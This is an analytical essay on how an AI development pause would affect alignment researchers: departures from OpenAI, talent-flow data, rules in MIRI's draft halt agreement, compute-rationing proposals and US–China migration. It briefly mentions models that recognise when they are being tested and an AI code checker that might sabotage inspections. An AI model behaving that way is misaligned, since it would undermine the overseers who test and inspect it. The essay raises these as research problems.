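OpenAI has also placed more of its safety work inside the teams that build models. When Heidecke's departure became public, the company put Mia Glaese in charge of both research and safety, and said that good safety decisions require understanding what a model can do. Later in 2026 it split up a team that assessed catastrophic risks and moved the biological and cyber work to model-building teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* argues in favour that warnings can pile up unread in a central team, while the people closest to the models don't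 write the assessments. The change could matter in a pause, because safety staff in model-building teams would find their own teams at a standstill, and the colleagues they know best would be capabilities researchers.

### How a small field can break or regroup

Only a few people may know how to do a particular kind of alignment research. If they leave, the work may stop, even if hundreds of other safety staff remain. But in such a small field, most of the experts have met, and one who finds a good job can bring in the others.

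Suppose three people at a lab know how to run a certain kind of test, and each has a 30 per cent chance of leaving in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that the lab loses all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent. If they have close ties and always stay or leave together, the chance is 30 per cent, about eleven times as high.

The same close ties that make a research line easier for one employer to lose also make it easier for another to restart. If the three leave and each picks at random among ten employers, the chance that they all end up at the same one is one in a hundred, whereas moving as a group keeps them together.

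Brundage's resignation from OpenAI coincided with the end of its AGI Readiness team, and Rosie Campbell, who had worked with him, resigned afterwards. She named both the team's closure and his departure as reasons for leaving, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*. Two resignations are too few to show how much each reason counted.

Superalignment is a less clear case. Sutskever and Leike resigned, the team closed within days, and about half the wider group had left by August. This looks like a chain reaction, but Kokotajlo told Goldman that nobody had coordinated it and described "people sort of individually giving up". They may all have been reacting to the same things, such as the shortage of computing power or a loss of trust in the management, in which case many would have left whatever their colleagues did. OpenAI could also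 have appointed new leaders and kept the rest of the team together, but it chose to close the team, so the loss of two people didn't by itself end the research.

The evidence that colleagues regrouped is stronger. Townsend reported in *Former OpenAI exec that quit for 'safety concerns' joins rival company* that Leike joined Anthropic less than two weeks after resigning and publicly urged others to join the new team. Schulman and Wu also went to Anthropic, and Vallone joined its alignment team in 2026.

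The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reports that Vallone had spent three years at OpenAI and founded a research team there. *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* (Brandom, 2026) describes the move as part of a pattern in which Anthropic keeps drawing alignment researchers away from OpenAI. A group of former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, so many of its early employees already knew the people it was hiring.

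Even a researcher with no friends at Anthropic would have had good reason to apply, because it pays well, is in the same city and does more alignment research than almost anyone. The case that ties drew people there would be much stronger if most of the eight untraced people from 2024 turned out to have joined Leike's own team.

AI safety researchers have professional ties across employers, as the three whom OpenAI fired illustrate. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that one of them came from Anthropic, one had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, and one was a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. They had started a joint paper on monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour before any of them took their latest jobs at OpenAI. Contacts like these should help all three find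 work. They also warn that the firings have made former colleagues afraid to work closely with outsiders. If that fear lasts, the people still at OpenAI will have fewer such contacts when they need new jobs.

The clearest example of colleagues moving as a group comes from outside AI safety. Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported that three founding members of Thinking Machines returned together to OpenAI in January 2026. An employer that wants a working team can evidently hire several of its members at once, at least when it has money and a use for them.

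### What employment records add

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) mapped moves between firms on a much larger scale in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, covering the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. They identified AI jobs by searching for keywords in job titles and descriptions in a database of about 535 million employment records.

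AI workers increasingly went to the same few firms. The tenth of firms that hired the most took 73 per cent of the arrivals in 2022, up from about 56 per cent in 2010. Firms that had already hired many AI workers also attracted more than their share of new ones. Li and colleagues estimated that in the United States, a firm with ten times another's past AI hires attracts about eleven times as many new ones, compared with about nine times for other jobs. The estimated exponents were 1.046 for AI jobs and 0.965 for other jobs, where 1 means that new hires are proportional to past hires.

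One would expect this if recruits brought in their former colleagues, but also if some firms were consistently richer or more attractive, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Their network counts moves from one firm to another but doesn't record who had worked with whom, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations. It also doesn't identify safety staff, and it ends in 2022, before most of the present boom.

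The leading firms also changed more often in AI than elsewhere. In an average year, about 73 per cent of the most central American firms for AI workers kept that position, compared with about 91 per cent for other workers. If one big employer stopped hiring, others might well take its place, as Anthropic did for people leaving OpenAI, but only if they still wanted to hire.

### Leaving while rivals are hiring

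Everyone in the table left during an AI boom. Four of the nine people with a known destination went to a rival lab that was expanding. Sutskever needed investors to back a new AI company, and Aschenbrenner also needed investors. Only the three who went to nonprofits took jobs that didn't depend directly on the AI race, though nonprofits still need donors.

This makes the OpenAI cases a good guide to a pause by one company, because a researcher who left a paused lab would find much the same job market that Leike found in May 2024. They are a poor guide to an industry-wide pause, because if Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the rest had also stopped hiring, Leike might have had no team to invite anyone to. Knowing people helps a researcher only if one of them has a job to offer, as was the case for the academics who fled Germany in the 1930s.

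A pause would also remove some people's reasons for leaving, as it would have for Coxon at Anthropic. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company hadn't paused some of its work in 2026. Freedman offered no figures, and Robinson quit after that partial pause had begun. But the argument is plausible, so the 2024 departure rate, with about half the group leaving within months, could overestimate how many would leave during a pause that staff believed in.

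Reassignment within the company is the outcome most likely to carry over to an industry-wide pause, because it doesn't require a rival employer. It is also the least publicly documented. Nobody has published what the roughly 16 people who stayed in 2024, or the members of Mission Alignment, were working on a year after their teams closed.

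## Whether alignment research would stay legal and possible during a pause

A paused lab can keep its alignment researchers busy only if it has work that is legal and worth doing. Researchers who are allowed to continue their work much as before have little reason to leave, even if they have good offers.

Most proposals for slowing AI give little detail about which experiments would remain legal. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI in November 2025 is the most detailed, so it is the best guide to what an alignment researcher could still do.

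### Limits on the size of training runs

Scher and colleagues propose banning any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took. Further training of models that existed before the agreement would be limited to 10^23 operations. Runs above 10^22 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and the company would first have to show its code and data. Smaller runs would need no permission.

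Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10^22 operations in around a week. At that speed they would need ten weeks for 10^23 and about two years for 10^24. Sixteen is also the most such chips that anyone could connect outside a monitored facility.

The limits would cover even alignment researchers who never build a model from scratch, because the draft counts fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) as training. But most fine-tuning uses little computation, often because it involves only a small set of examples. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a fragment of text) in the training data. Fine-tuning a model of 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^8 operations, or about 4 × 10^19. That is less than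 half of one per cent of the amount that would require approval. An owner could fine-tune even a trillion-parameter model on about 1.7 billion tokens before needing approval. Reinforcement learning can take far more computation, since the model practises the same tasks many times, and a lab's larger reinforcement learning experiments would probably need an inspector's approval.

### Controlled and banned research

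The rules on research matter more to alignment researchers, because they apply no matter how few chips a project uses. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better AI chips, methods of training across scattered computers, and training improvements that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to develop. An international technical body would classify this research as either controlled or banned. Researchers could continue controlled research if they let the body monitor it. Nobody could conduct, fund, teach, host or publish banned research.

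The article that sets out these classes neither restricts alignment research by name nor exempts it. The drafters clearly expect the research to continue, since one condition they suggest for ending the halt is that the alignment field has a years-long record of solving its problems. The table separates what the draft settles from what a reader has to infer.

| Kind of alignment work | What the draft settles | Inference |
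|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, which studies a model's internal workings | People may go on running existing models, under monitoring on large clusters | Legal, unless a finding shows how to make training cheaper or models more capable |
| Evaluation | The technical body may exempt safety evaluations from the training limits, and may test newly trained models itself | Legal and probably encouraged |
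| Training methods that change a model's values | Fine-tuning counts as training; runs above 10^22 may use only techniques on an approved list | Mostly legal on a small scale; some methods controlled, a few perhaps banned |
| Oversight of stronger models by weaker ones | People may run both models, but may not train a new one above the limits | Legal with existing models; doubtful if the method also makes the stronger model more useful |

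An interpretability researcher could accidentally discover something restricted. If a study found that half of a model's internals contributed nothing to its answers, the finding might show how to train an equally good model for less. Under the draft, each country would set up a secure channel for reporting such discoveries. The researcher would have to report the finding and probably could not publish it.

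Training methods are the hardest to classify. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, began largely as safety research and then helped turn language models into popular products. A regulator who saw the early experiments might reasonably have put it in either class. A new alignment method also won't be on the approved list. A researcher could test it in small runs but would have to persuade the technical body before trying it above 10^22 operations, where a lab would most want to know whether it works.

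Research on oversight has a similar problem. In one approach, a weak model grades a stronger one's answers, and researchers train the stronger model on those grades, hoping it will use its full ability without copying the grader's mistakes. If this succeeds, they get more ability out of the same model, which is close to what the restrictions are meant to prevent. In their notes, Scher and colleagues extend the ban to advances in algorithms for running models as well as training them. A new way for several weak models to check a strong one might fall under the ban if it also improved the strong model's answers.

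The head of the technical body could also move the boundary at once if waiting posed a security risk, and the change would last thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to extend it. A researcher halfway through a two-year project would have to plan for such a change, and someone with a good offer from a hospital or a bank might prefer the more predictable job.

The draft would let people keep running existing models, but that permission depends on what the models can do. Scher and colleagues based it on the models of August 2025, which did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. They write that if a model could do a large part of AI development, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. By June 2026, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research by the time any agreement began.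 One measure in the later paper would restrict chips to running models on an approved list. A halt that began now might therefore keep alignment researchers from using the models they most want to study, unless governments made an exception for them.

### Interviews, monitoring and whistleblowers

Governments would have to watch researchers to check that nobody was doing banned research. Scher lists 28 ways to do this or otherwise build confidence that countries are complying, but does not specify which research a country should ban. Inspectors could interview researchers, install monitoring software on their work devices, use AI to check their code, and review their plans and papers in advance. The strictest options include lie detectors, sting operations and secure offices where phones are not allowed.

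A legal ban would itself deter much frontier research. Scher's informal guess that effort on this research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level is based on how people and companies usually respond when something becomes a crime: most obey, investors withdraw, and the work acquires a stigma. The guess depends on people believing the ban will be enforced, and it doesn't cover alignment research. Some of the stigma and investors' caution could spread to related work that remains legal, but alignment could also gain some of the effort that frontier research lost.

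Alignment researchers at frontier labs could expect some of the closest monitoring. Scher counts people as high-risk if their legitimate work resembles banned research or if they have the expertise and resources to do it, and lists OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of high-risk organisations. Someone who fine-tunes frontier models to make them more honest fits this description well.

Such monitoring would make staying less attractive, but leaving might not end it. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments monitor the employment of people who used to work on restricted topics, as well as people who now work in adjacent fields. A former pre-training engineer who took a job at a hospital would still be monitored, but would at least avoid the office inspections and the review of papers. An alignment researcher who had never done restricted work might avoid monitoring entirely by moving to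 an unrelated field, and so would have more to gain from leaving.

Review before publication could also weaken researchers' outside options. If an inspector held a researcher's work for six months, the researcher would have less to show an employer, like the Soviet physicists who had few papers. Scher thinks automated checks could be much faster than the ethics boards that review medical studies. If so, the delay would matter less than the risk of refusal.

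Under the draft, the United States and China would interview researchers, though a researcher's home country could supervise. These interviews could frighten some people more than others. An American citizen in San Francisco might find it merely odd to be interviewed by a Chinese official, but a colleague who is a Chinese citizen with parents in Shanghai might see it as a strong reason to leave the field.

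Many safety researchers may well put up with all this. Scher points out that monitoring software is already widespread in companies, and that the outside inspectors overseeing it would be the new element. Many safety researchers also fear the technology that the rules are meant to stop. Most of the Russian scientists in Ball's survey favoured limits on weapons researchers' freedom to work abroad, though nobody has asked alignment researchers the equivalent question.

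Whistleblower protections could make some researchers more willing to stay. Scher and colleagues would forbid employers to dismiss or blacklist people who report violations in good faith, cancel any contract that silenced them, and offer asylum to them and their families. Scher also raises the possibility of rewards, like those of an American financial regulator that has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. Kokotajlo had to risk his OpenAI shares to speak freely. Under these rules, a researcher in his position could report an illegal training run and keep both the job and the shares. Complaints about safety would be protected only if they concerned violations of the agreement or other serious risks of human extinction.

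Scher warns that governments or others could misuse the same tools to repress political opponents, spy too widely or suppress legitimate research, and that well-meaning officials could damage unrestricted work by applying the rules badly. Alignment research could easily suffer such damage because it closely resembles the research a halt would ban. Inspectors would tend to reject projects, since wrongly approving a dangerous one would cause a scandal and wrongly blocking a safe one might bring only a complaint from the researcher. This would be so unless the technical body gave them some reason to care about the projects they blocked.

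### Rationing computing power

Other proposals would ration computing power and leave the research legal. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, consider a cap that limits capabilities research to 15 per cent of a company's computing power, with more going to customers and safety research. They estimate this would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by a year. In their example of a somewhat looser cap, the share for capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 per cent, and the share for other research, including safety, rises from 4 to 11 per cent. If the number of researchers stayed the same, each alignment researcher would have nearly three times as much computing power.

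A cap of this kind needs a definition of capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose one that exempts narrow safety work. But they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss actual capabilities research, and they suggest that dropping the safety exemption could make the rule easier to apply. Alignment researchers would then have to compete with their capabilities colleagues for the same 15 per cent, though this would hardly affect theorists who need little computing power.

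The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers a way round the problem of defining safety research. Companies would have to use at least 70 per cent of their computing power for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, and would normally have to publish the code and results of their safety research. A company could pass off capabilities research as safety research, but publishing it would give competitors the same benefits. The safety share would start at about 5 per cent and rise if the rule worked.

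Publication would help alignment researchers who wanted to change jobs, since other employers could judge work that now stays inside a lab. It might also make researchers who had been thinking of leaving in order to publish happier in their current jobs. The AI Futures Project warns that publication might lead companies to keep their best code out of safety experiments for fear of leaking it, which would make the experiments less relevant to real models.

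The same proposal includes a much harsher stopgap. To halt progress quickly, the government could require companies to use their chips only to serve customers and leave the rest idle. Alignment researchers at the labs would have no chips for experiments, even those MIRI's agreement would allow. The AI Futures Project would like to reserve a share of the chips for safety, but thinks this would complicate a rule that is appealing because it is simple. Few researchers would resign over a month of this, but more might over a year.

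Even without such a rule, paying customers would compete with alignment researchers for any chips that a pause freed. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare taking extra computing power for safety from customers with taking it from capabilities research. In a case where full-speed development has a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety early on lowers the chance to 51 per cent. The best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers it by less than one further percentage point. The percentages depend on the model's assumptions, but if the general result is right, labs could expand safety research a good deal by taking computing power from customers. A lab that had stopped training new models might be less willing to do this, because its customers would be its main source of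 income.

### Waiting periods and Plan A

Amodei rejects a pause but proposes a speed limit. A company could not use a much more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones for the first 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. As worded, the proposed rule would let alignment researchers study the new model from the first day, and use it as an assistant in work that did not improve capabilities. For some weeks, the newest model would be more useful to them than to their colleagues in capabilities research, so the rule would give them little reason to leave.

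Longer delays could affect safety work too. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies might use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Ideally, the project would exempt safety research, but not if the exemption made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) also discusses a freeze, which would bar everyone from using models above a set level of capability for AI research. Without an exemption, alignment researchers would still have jobs, permission and chips, but they would have to work with older AI assistants. AI assistants now do much of the work at the labs.

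Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, alignment research would continue for more than a decade with a steady supply of new models. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, describes a rule requiring data centres used for frontier training to publish their training methods and alignment techniques. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, companies could still research new algorithms, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. Alignment researchers could therefore pursue almost any idea, but they might not be allowed to apply it.

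Forethought objects that this would build up a public stock of powerful but forbidden techniques, which a country or company that broke the agreement could use all at once. If governments took the objection seriously, they would have to restrict the research itself, and Plan A would become more like MIRI's agreement. Researchers who stayed in alignment because Plan A let them work freely could face tighter rules some years later.

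IFP, a think tank in Washington, proposes that governments act once automated AI research crosses a threshold of serious risk. They would then encourage companies to move resources from the risky research to either wider use of AI or making it safer. Unlike most of these proposals, this one mentions talent as well as computing power. But it might not keep people in safety work, because a company that moved its staff into new products would also satisfy the rule.

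### What existing models leave to study

Even if alignment research stayed legal during a pause, researchers could run out of interesting things to study. Belrose predicted a "winter" for this reason, and Scher and colleagues accept part of the premise. They expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in much more capable systems. Both accounts imply that researchers would have to work without the most important models during a halt. Belrose saw this as a reason to keep building, but Scher and colleagues favor stopping because a failure in those more capable systems could be impossible to undo.

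Alignment researchers would still have plenty to do. Scher notes that today's evaluation methods work poorly on models that increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Nobody can yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do, or reliably remove a skill from it or make it refuse to use one. Researchers can study all these problems on existing models, and a government enforcing a halt would want the answers, so part of the alignment field could find new work in enforcing the pause. For instance, if inspectors relied on AI to check a lab's code, they would need to know that nobody could trick the checker and that it was not sabotaging the inspection.

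Scher and colleagues expect researchers to keep finding new prompting methods that make old models perform much better without retraining, and they want the technical body to watch for this.

But Amodei does not think any current model can build its own successor without human help, though one may soon be able to. If a halt began before then, nobody could observe how such a model behaves. Researchers could use an old, weak model to supervise one of the strongest models of 2026 and learn something about supervising a system more capable than its supervisor, but they could not check whether the result held for a system more capable than every human expert. This would also make MIRI's condition for ending the halt harder to meet, because alignment researchers would have to build their record of success on models weaker than the ones they were trying to make safe.

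Even if existing models are not enough to solve alignment, though, a researcher only needs them to keep the work interesting until the pause ends. They are almost certainly enough for a pause of two or three years. Nobody knows whether they are enough for a pause of several decades, which Scher and colleagues want the world to be ready for.

Evaluators would probably run out of work sooner than interpretability researchers, who understand so little of what happens inside present models that they could study one for years. Evaluators have the clearest legal protection in MIRI's draft, but many of them, like the researcher in San Francisco, spend their time testing each new release. If the releases stopped, they would have to look for deeper flaws in old models, help enforce the pause or find another job.

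## Whether researchers would move to countries that do not pause

Most alignment researchers could stay busy with existing models for a few years. Those who wanted to work on new models during a pause would need a lab in a country that had not paused, which in practice means China if the United States paused alone. About three-quarters of the world's top AI researchers work in one of those two countries, and few move from one to the other in mid-career.

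### Where top researchers work now

The Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, September 2026) compares where researchers earned their first degree with where they work. Between 2022 and 2025, the share working in China rose from 27.1 to 40.6 per cent, while the share working in the United States fell from 46.4 to 34.2 per cent, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

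"Top" here means having a paper at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. In 2025 it accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors, of whom Ma and Yang sampled about 40 per cent. This definition counts a doctoral student who ran a few experiments for one paper the same as the head of a lab, and leaves out an OpenAI engineer who never publishes. A stricter definition can change the ranking. In the previous edition of the study, MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), the United States was still far ahead as a workplace for the top 2 per cent. Neither edition separates alignment researchers from the rest.

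The smaller American share doesn't mean that researchers left. The American group more than doubled between 2019 and 2025, but the Chinese one grew much faster. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that NeurIPS accepted only 1,428 papers in 2019, and that 59 per cent of their authors were at American institutions. At about four authors a paper, that is roughly 3,200 people at American institutions, compared with about 8,800 in 2025.

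Almost all of China's gain since 2022 came from people who took their first degree there. Their share of all authors rose from about 46 to 57 per cent, and the proportion of them working in China rose from 57 to 69 per cent. People who both studied and worked in China therefore rose from 26 per cent of all authors in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025. About half of this increase came from growth in the number of Chinese graduates in the field, and half from a larger proportion of them working in China. People who worked in China but took their first degree elsewhere made up about 1 per cent of authors in either year.

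Some of the 69 per cent took a doctorate abroad and came back. To see how common this is, Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 NeurIPS authors who had first degrees from China and were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to China and three were in other countries. Fewer than two a year moved to China, in a period that included visa delays, espionage prosecutions that often collapsed, and a pandemic. With a sample of 100, the true share who moved to China over the six years could plausibly be from 5 to 18 per cent.

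These 100 came from a group of probably about 800 people, so a tenth of the group is about 80. More than 10,000 NeurIPS authors worked in China in 2025. Students who went home before publishing anything would add to the 80, but even ten times as many returnees would be less than a tenth of the total. Most of China's gain must therefore have come from people who never left.

This is compatible with the number of DeepSeek researchers who returned to China from abroad. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution (2026) studied the 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 53.5 per cent had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3 per cent ended up in China. These figures can't show how likely a researcher in San Francisco is to leave, because a sample of people who wrote papers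 for a Chinese company will naturally include many who returned and few who stayed in America. They do suggest that returnees matter more at China's frontier labs than in the field as a whole, since 80 of the researchers once had an American affiliation.

The Carnegie Endowment study also found 30 researchers with Chinese first degrees working in the United States for every one with an American first degree working in China. This ratio includes people who moved in any year, though news reports have described it as a flow of people in 2025. Recent policy may hardly show in any of these figures. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) points out that many of the people in the study chose a country years before the latest American visa restrictions and research cuts.

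### Chinese nationals in American labs

Chinese citizens are the people in American labs who could most realistically move to China. They speak the language, need no visa, and are sought by Chinese companies. Ant Group, Taobao and the video platform Kuaishou had stands at NeurIPS to attract people back from overseas, according to KrASIA, and Yao Shunyu, a leading researcher at OpenAI, moved to Tencent.

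Many researchers in the AI labs are from China. According to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), 15 per cent of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 have at least one degree from a Chinese university, and a leaked list showed that half of the first team at Meta's superintelligence lab came from China. A degree is only a rough guide to citizenship, and nobody has published comparable figures for safety teams.

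A researcher with teenage children in a Californian school has a strong reason to stay. But most urban Chinese researchers now in their twenties and thirties grew up under the one-child policy, so many have ageing parents in China with no other child nearby, which gives them a reason to return.

American security rules give Chinese staff more reason to leave, and affect safety work in particular. Under the deemed-export rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) explains that companies can share some controlled technology with nationals of partner countries without a licence, but no similar exception covers Chinese nationals. The government's policy is to refuse licences for sharing technical data about weapons with Chinese nationals. A lab can't always tell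 in advance what a model will reveal, so it may have to keep Chinese staff away from tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. A Chinese evaluator could lose much of the job this way, while a Chinese interpretability researcher might notice little change.

The United States generally lets researchers leave, though they can't take trade secrets or controlled technology with them. Leaving China may be harder. In 2025 DeepSeek's parent company reportedly held some employees' passports, and Chinese officials advised prominent AI researchers not to visit the United States. Lohn (2026) told an American government commission that China had "tempted or coerced" AI researchers to come, through recruitment programmes and Operation Fox Hunt, officially a campaign to bring back fugitives. Someone who moved to Beijing for a three-year pause might not be able to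 return afterwards, because either government could prevent it.

### Other foreign nationals

Just Security cites a 2023 CSET estimate that around 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. That figure includes naturalised citizens and green card holders, who can stay even if they lose their jobs. Researchers on temporary work visas have much less security.

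The usual visa is the H-1B. Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*, reports that the government approved 219 people at Anthropic for it between the 2021 and 2026 fiscal years. An H-1B worker who loses a job has 60 days to find another employer willing to sponsor them, change to another visa or leave. The Trump administration has proposed ending this grace period. It has also proposed a fee of $103,265 on some H-1B petitions, after a judge blocked an earlier fee of $100,000. It has suspended Microsoft, Adobe and several other companies from a programme that leads to green cards. People born in India or China already wait much longer for a green card than most others, because the law limits how many people born in each country can receive one in a year.

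If a pause brought layoffs, hundreds of capabilities researchers and some alignment researchers might be looking for visa sponsors in the same 60 days. A nonprofit that wanted to hire one might not have an immigration lawyer, and the proposed fee, if it applied to the nonprofit's petition, would raise the first-year cost of a $200,000 job by about half. Some foreign researchers would then have to go home even if they wanted to stay in America and work on safety. They might take an ordinary software job in Toronto or Bangalore and never work on a frontier model again. Someone counting moves abroad would see a brain drain, even though these researchers had not left to join a lab that hadn't paused.

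Government safety jobs would also be hard for them to get. In early 2026, *Major government research lab appears to be squeezing out foreign scientists* reported new limits on foreign scientists at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the American government's centre for testing advanced AI. The article also described a letter demanding that the institute pause the rumoured policies until Congress could consider them. Eleven senators have also urged the Energy Secretary to bar Chinese citizens from the national laboratories, according to NewKerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026).

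Seniority probably matters as much as nationality. An analyst in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) expects elite researchers and founders to keep the contacts and money they need to cross borders, while students and mid-career engineers become less mobile. But junior people can also move in large numbers when they have no post to give up, as the figures on new physics PhDs show. Someone who finishes a doctorate in alignment at an American university in the first year of a pause, with a visa about to expire, may be more likely to leave than anyone now working at a lab.

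### American citizens

Citizens of the pausing country have no visa to lose, so a layoff doesn't force them abroad. Very few Americans have gone to work on AI in China, even though there are well-paid jobs there. The Carnegie Endowment figures imply that about 1,800 people in the sample of more than 10,000 had a Chinese first degree and worked outside China. Even if all of them worked in the United States, the 30-to-1 ratio would mean that only about 60 people with American first degrees worked in China. Some of those 60 were probably Chinese citizens who had returned home after college in the United States.

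To attract more foreigners, China has introduced a visa for scientists and offered large research grants over the past two years, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), but few have come. An American who doesn't speak Chinese would struggle in most labs there, and a spouse might be unable to work. Joining a Chinese lab would also probably rule out later work for the American government, including work on safety.

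The US government can restrict what Americans do abroad without stopping them from leaving. Since October 2022, US rules have required citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before they support the production of certain advanced chips in China. A government committed to a pause could extend such a rule to frontier AI. The rule would apply even to researchers who had already left, and citizens could get around it only by breaking the law or giving up their citizenship.

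### Eighteen days in June 2026

The United States briefly tried a rule that divided lab staff by nationality. On 12 June 2026, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that this included its own foreign employees. The company could not sort its customers by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone and kept its other models running.

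The government was worried that someone had found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, and Anthropic thought the danger was minor. But according to Just Security, officials had previously considered barring foreign staff at American labs from frontier models in general, and dropped the idea after the industry objected. Such controls were rare before then. A former Biden administration official told ChinaTalk that the administration had mostly exempted emerging technologies from the deemed-export rule because it feared the effect on business.

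新智元's *Karpathy被踢？* (2026), a Chinese commentary written during the ban, named Chris Olah among the people it might affect. Olah, a Canadian co-founder of Anthropic, pioneered the study of models' internal workings. The commentary did not establish his immigration status, and the ban may have exempted green-card holders, because American export law generally treats them like citizens. Still, such an order could keep some leading alignment researchers away from the models they most need to study.

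On 30 June the Commerce Secretary wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence, "including deemed export", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The ban had lasted 18 days.

No evidence has emerged that anyone moved to another country because of the ban. Employers abroad did notice it. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called it "a massive wake-up call" in BetaKit's *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*. But few people can sell a house and find a job overseas in 18 days, and most would wait to see whether the order lasted. Anthropic had also filed confidentially for a stock market listing less than two weeks earlier, which gave its employees an unusually good financial reason to stay. The lack of known departures is therefore weak evidence of how researchers would respond to a ban that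 lasted a year. Anthropic still considers the risk real, and in its public filing that autumn it warned investors that the government might take "targeted immigration or visa actions" against its staff, as Rahman reported.

An American pause with a ban like this would affect foreign alignment researchers much more than a pause alone. Last year's models are their main reason to stay, and the ban would stop them from using the best ones.

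### Safety jobs and capabilities jobs abroad

There seems to be no count of safety jobs by country, so the table is a rough sketch based on general knowledge of the main employers.

| Place | Employers for safety work | Employers for capabilities work | Main obstacle for someone from a San Francisco lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, universities, London offices of American labs | Google DeepMind and other American-owned labs | Much lower pay outside the labs |
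| Canada | University institutes and nonprofits, mainly in Montreal | Cohere and some research offices | Few posts at frontier scale |
| European Union | The European Commission's AI Office, universities | Mistral and smaller companies | Few technical safety posts |
| Singapore | A publicly funded safety institute, universities | Regional offices and modest local labs | A small number of posts |
| Gulf states | A few university posts | State-backed labs with money and chips | Few colleagues in alignment |
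| China | Universities, state-backed institutes, small company teams | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, Tencent and others | Language, and suspicion from both governments |

Britain would be the easiest destination for most alignment researchers. They could work in English, with colleagues many of them already know, and Britain's Global Talent visa doesn't tie the holder to one employer. But the AI Security Institute pays much less for alignment work than Anthropic does in the same city. The institute also couldn't offer new frontier models if the companies that supply them had stopped training.

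Britain's frontier labs might have to pause even if Britain did not. Google owns DeepMind, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which have offices in London, are also American companies. An American law could stop these companies from training new models anywhere, so a researcher who transferred from San Francisco to London might face the same halt there. No lab outside China and the American companies works at the same scale. Europe, the Middle East and Canada have all struggled to build AI companies as large as the American ones, according to The Edge Singapore.

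China therefore has most of the capabilities jobs that would remain during an American pause. Some of its universities have active alignment groups, and its labs need people to make models follow instructions and obey Chinese content rules. A safety researcher from an American lab might be able to get one of those jobs. But the work could be very different from their previous work, and a Chinese company might hesitate to give a recent Anthropic employee access to its unreleased models.

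### Why capabilities researchers would be likelier to go

A pause takes away a capabilities researcher's main work but leaves an alignment researcher much of theirs. This difference would matter even if the two had the same skills and opinions. The table uses invented units to apply the rule for leaving to four people after an American pause.

| Researcher | Value of staying | Value of a job in China | Cost of moving | Job in China less cost |
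|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities, American | 50 | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| Capabilities, Chinese | 50 | 90 | 15 | 75 |
| Alignment, American | 80 | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| Alignment, Chinese | 80 | 60 | 15 | 45 |

Only the Chinese capabilities researcher leaves, though the American one comes close to leaving. The job in China is worth less to the alignment researchers because few posts there match their interests. But if the Chinese alignment researcher lost both job and visa, they could not stay, and the job in China might well be the best one left.

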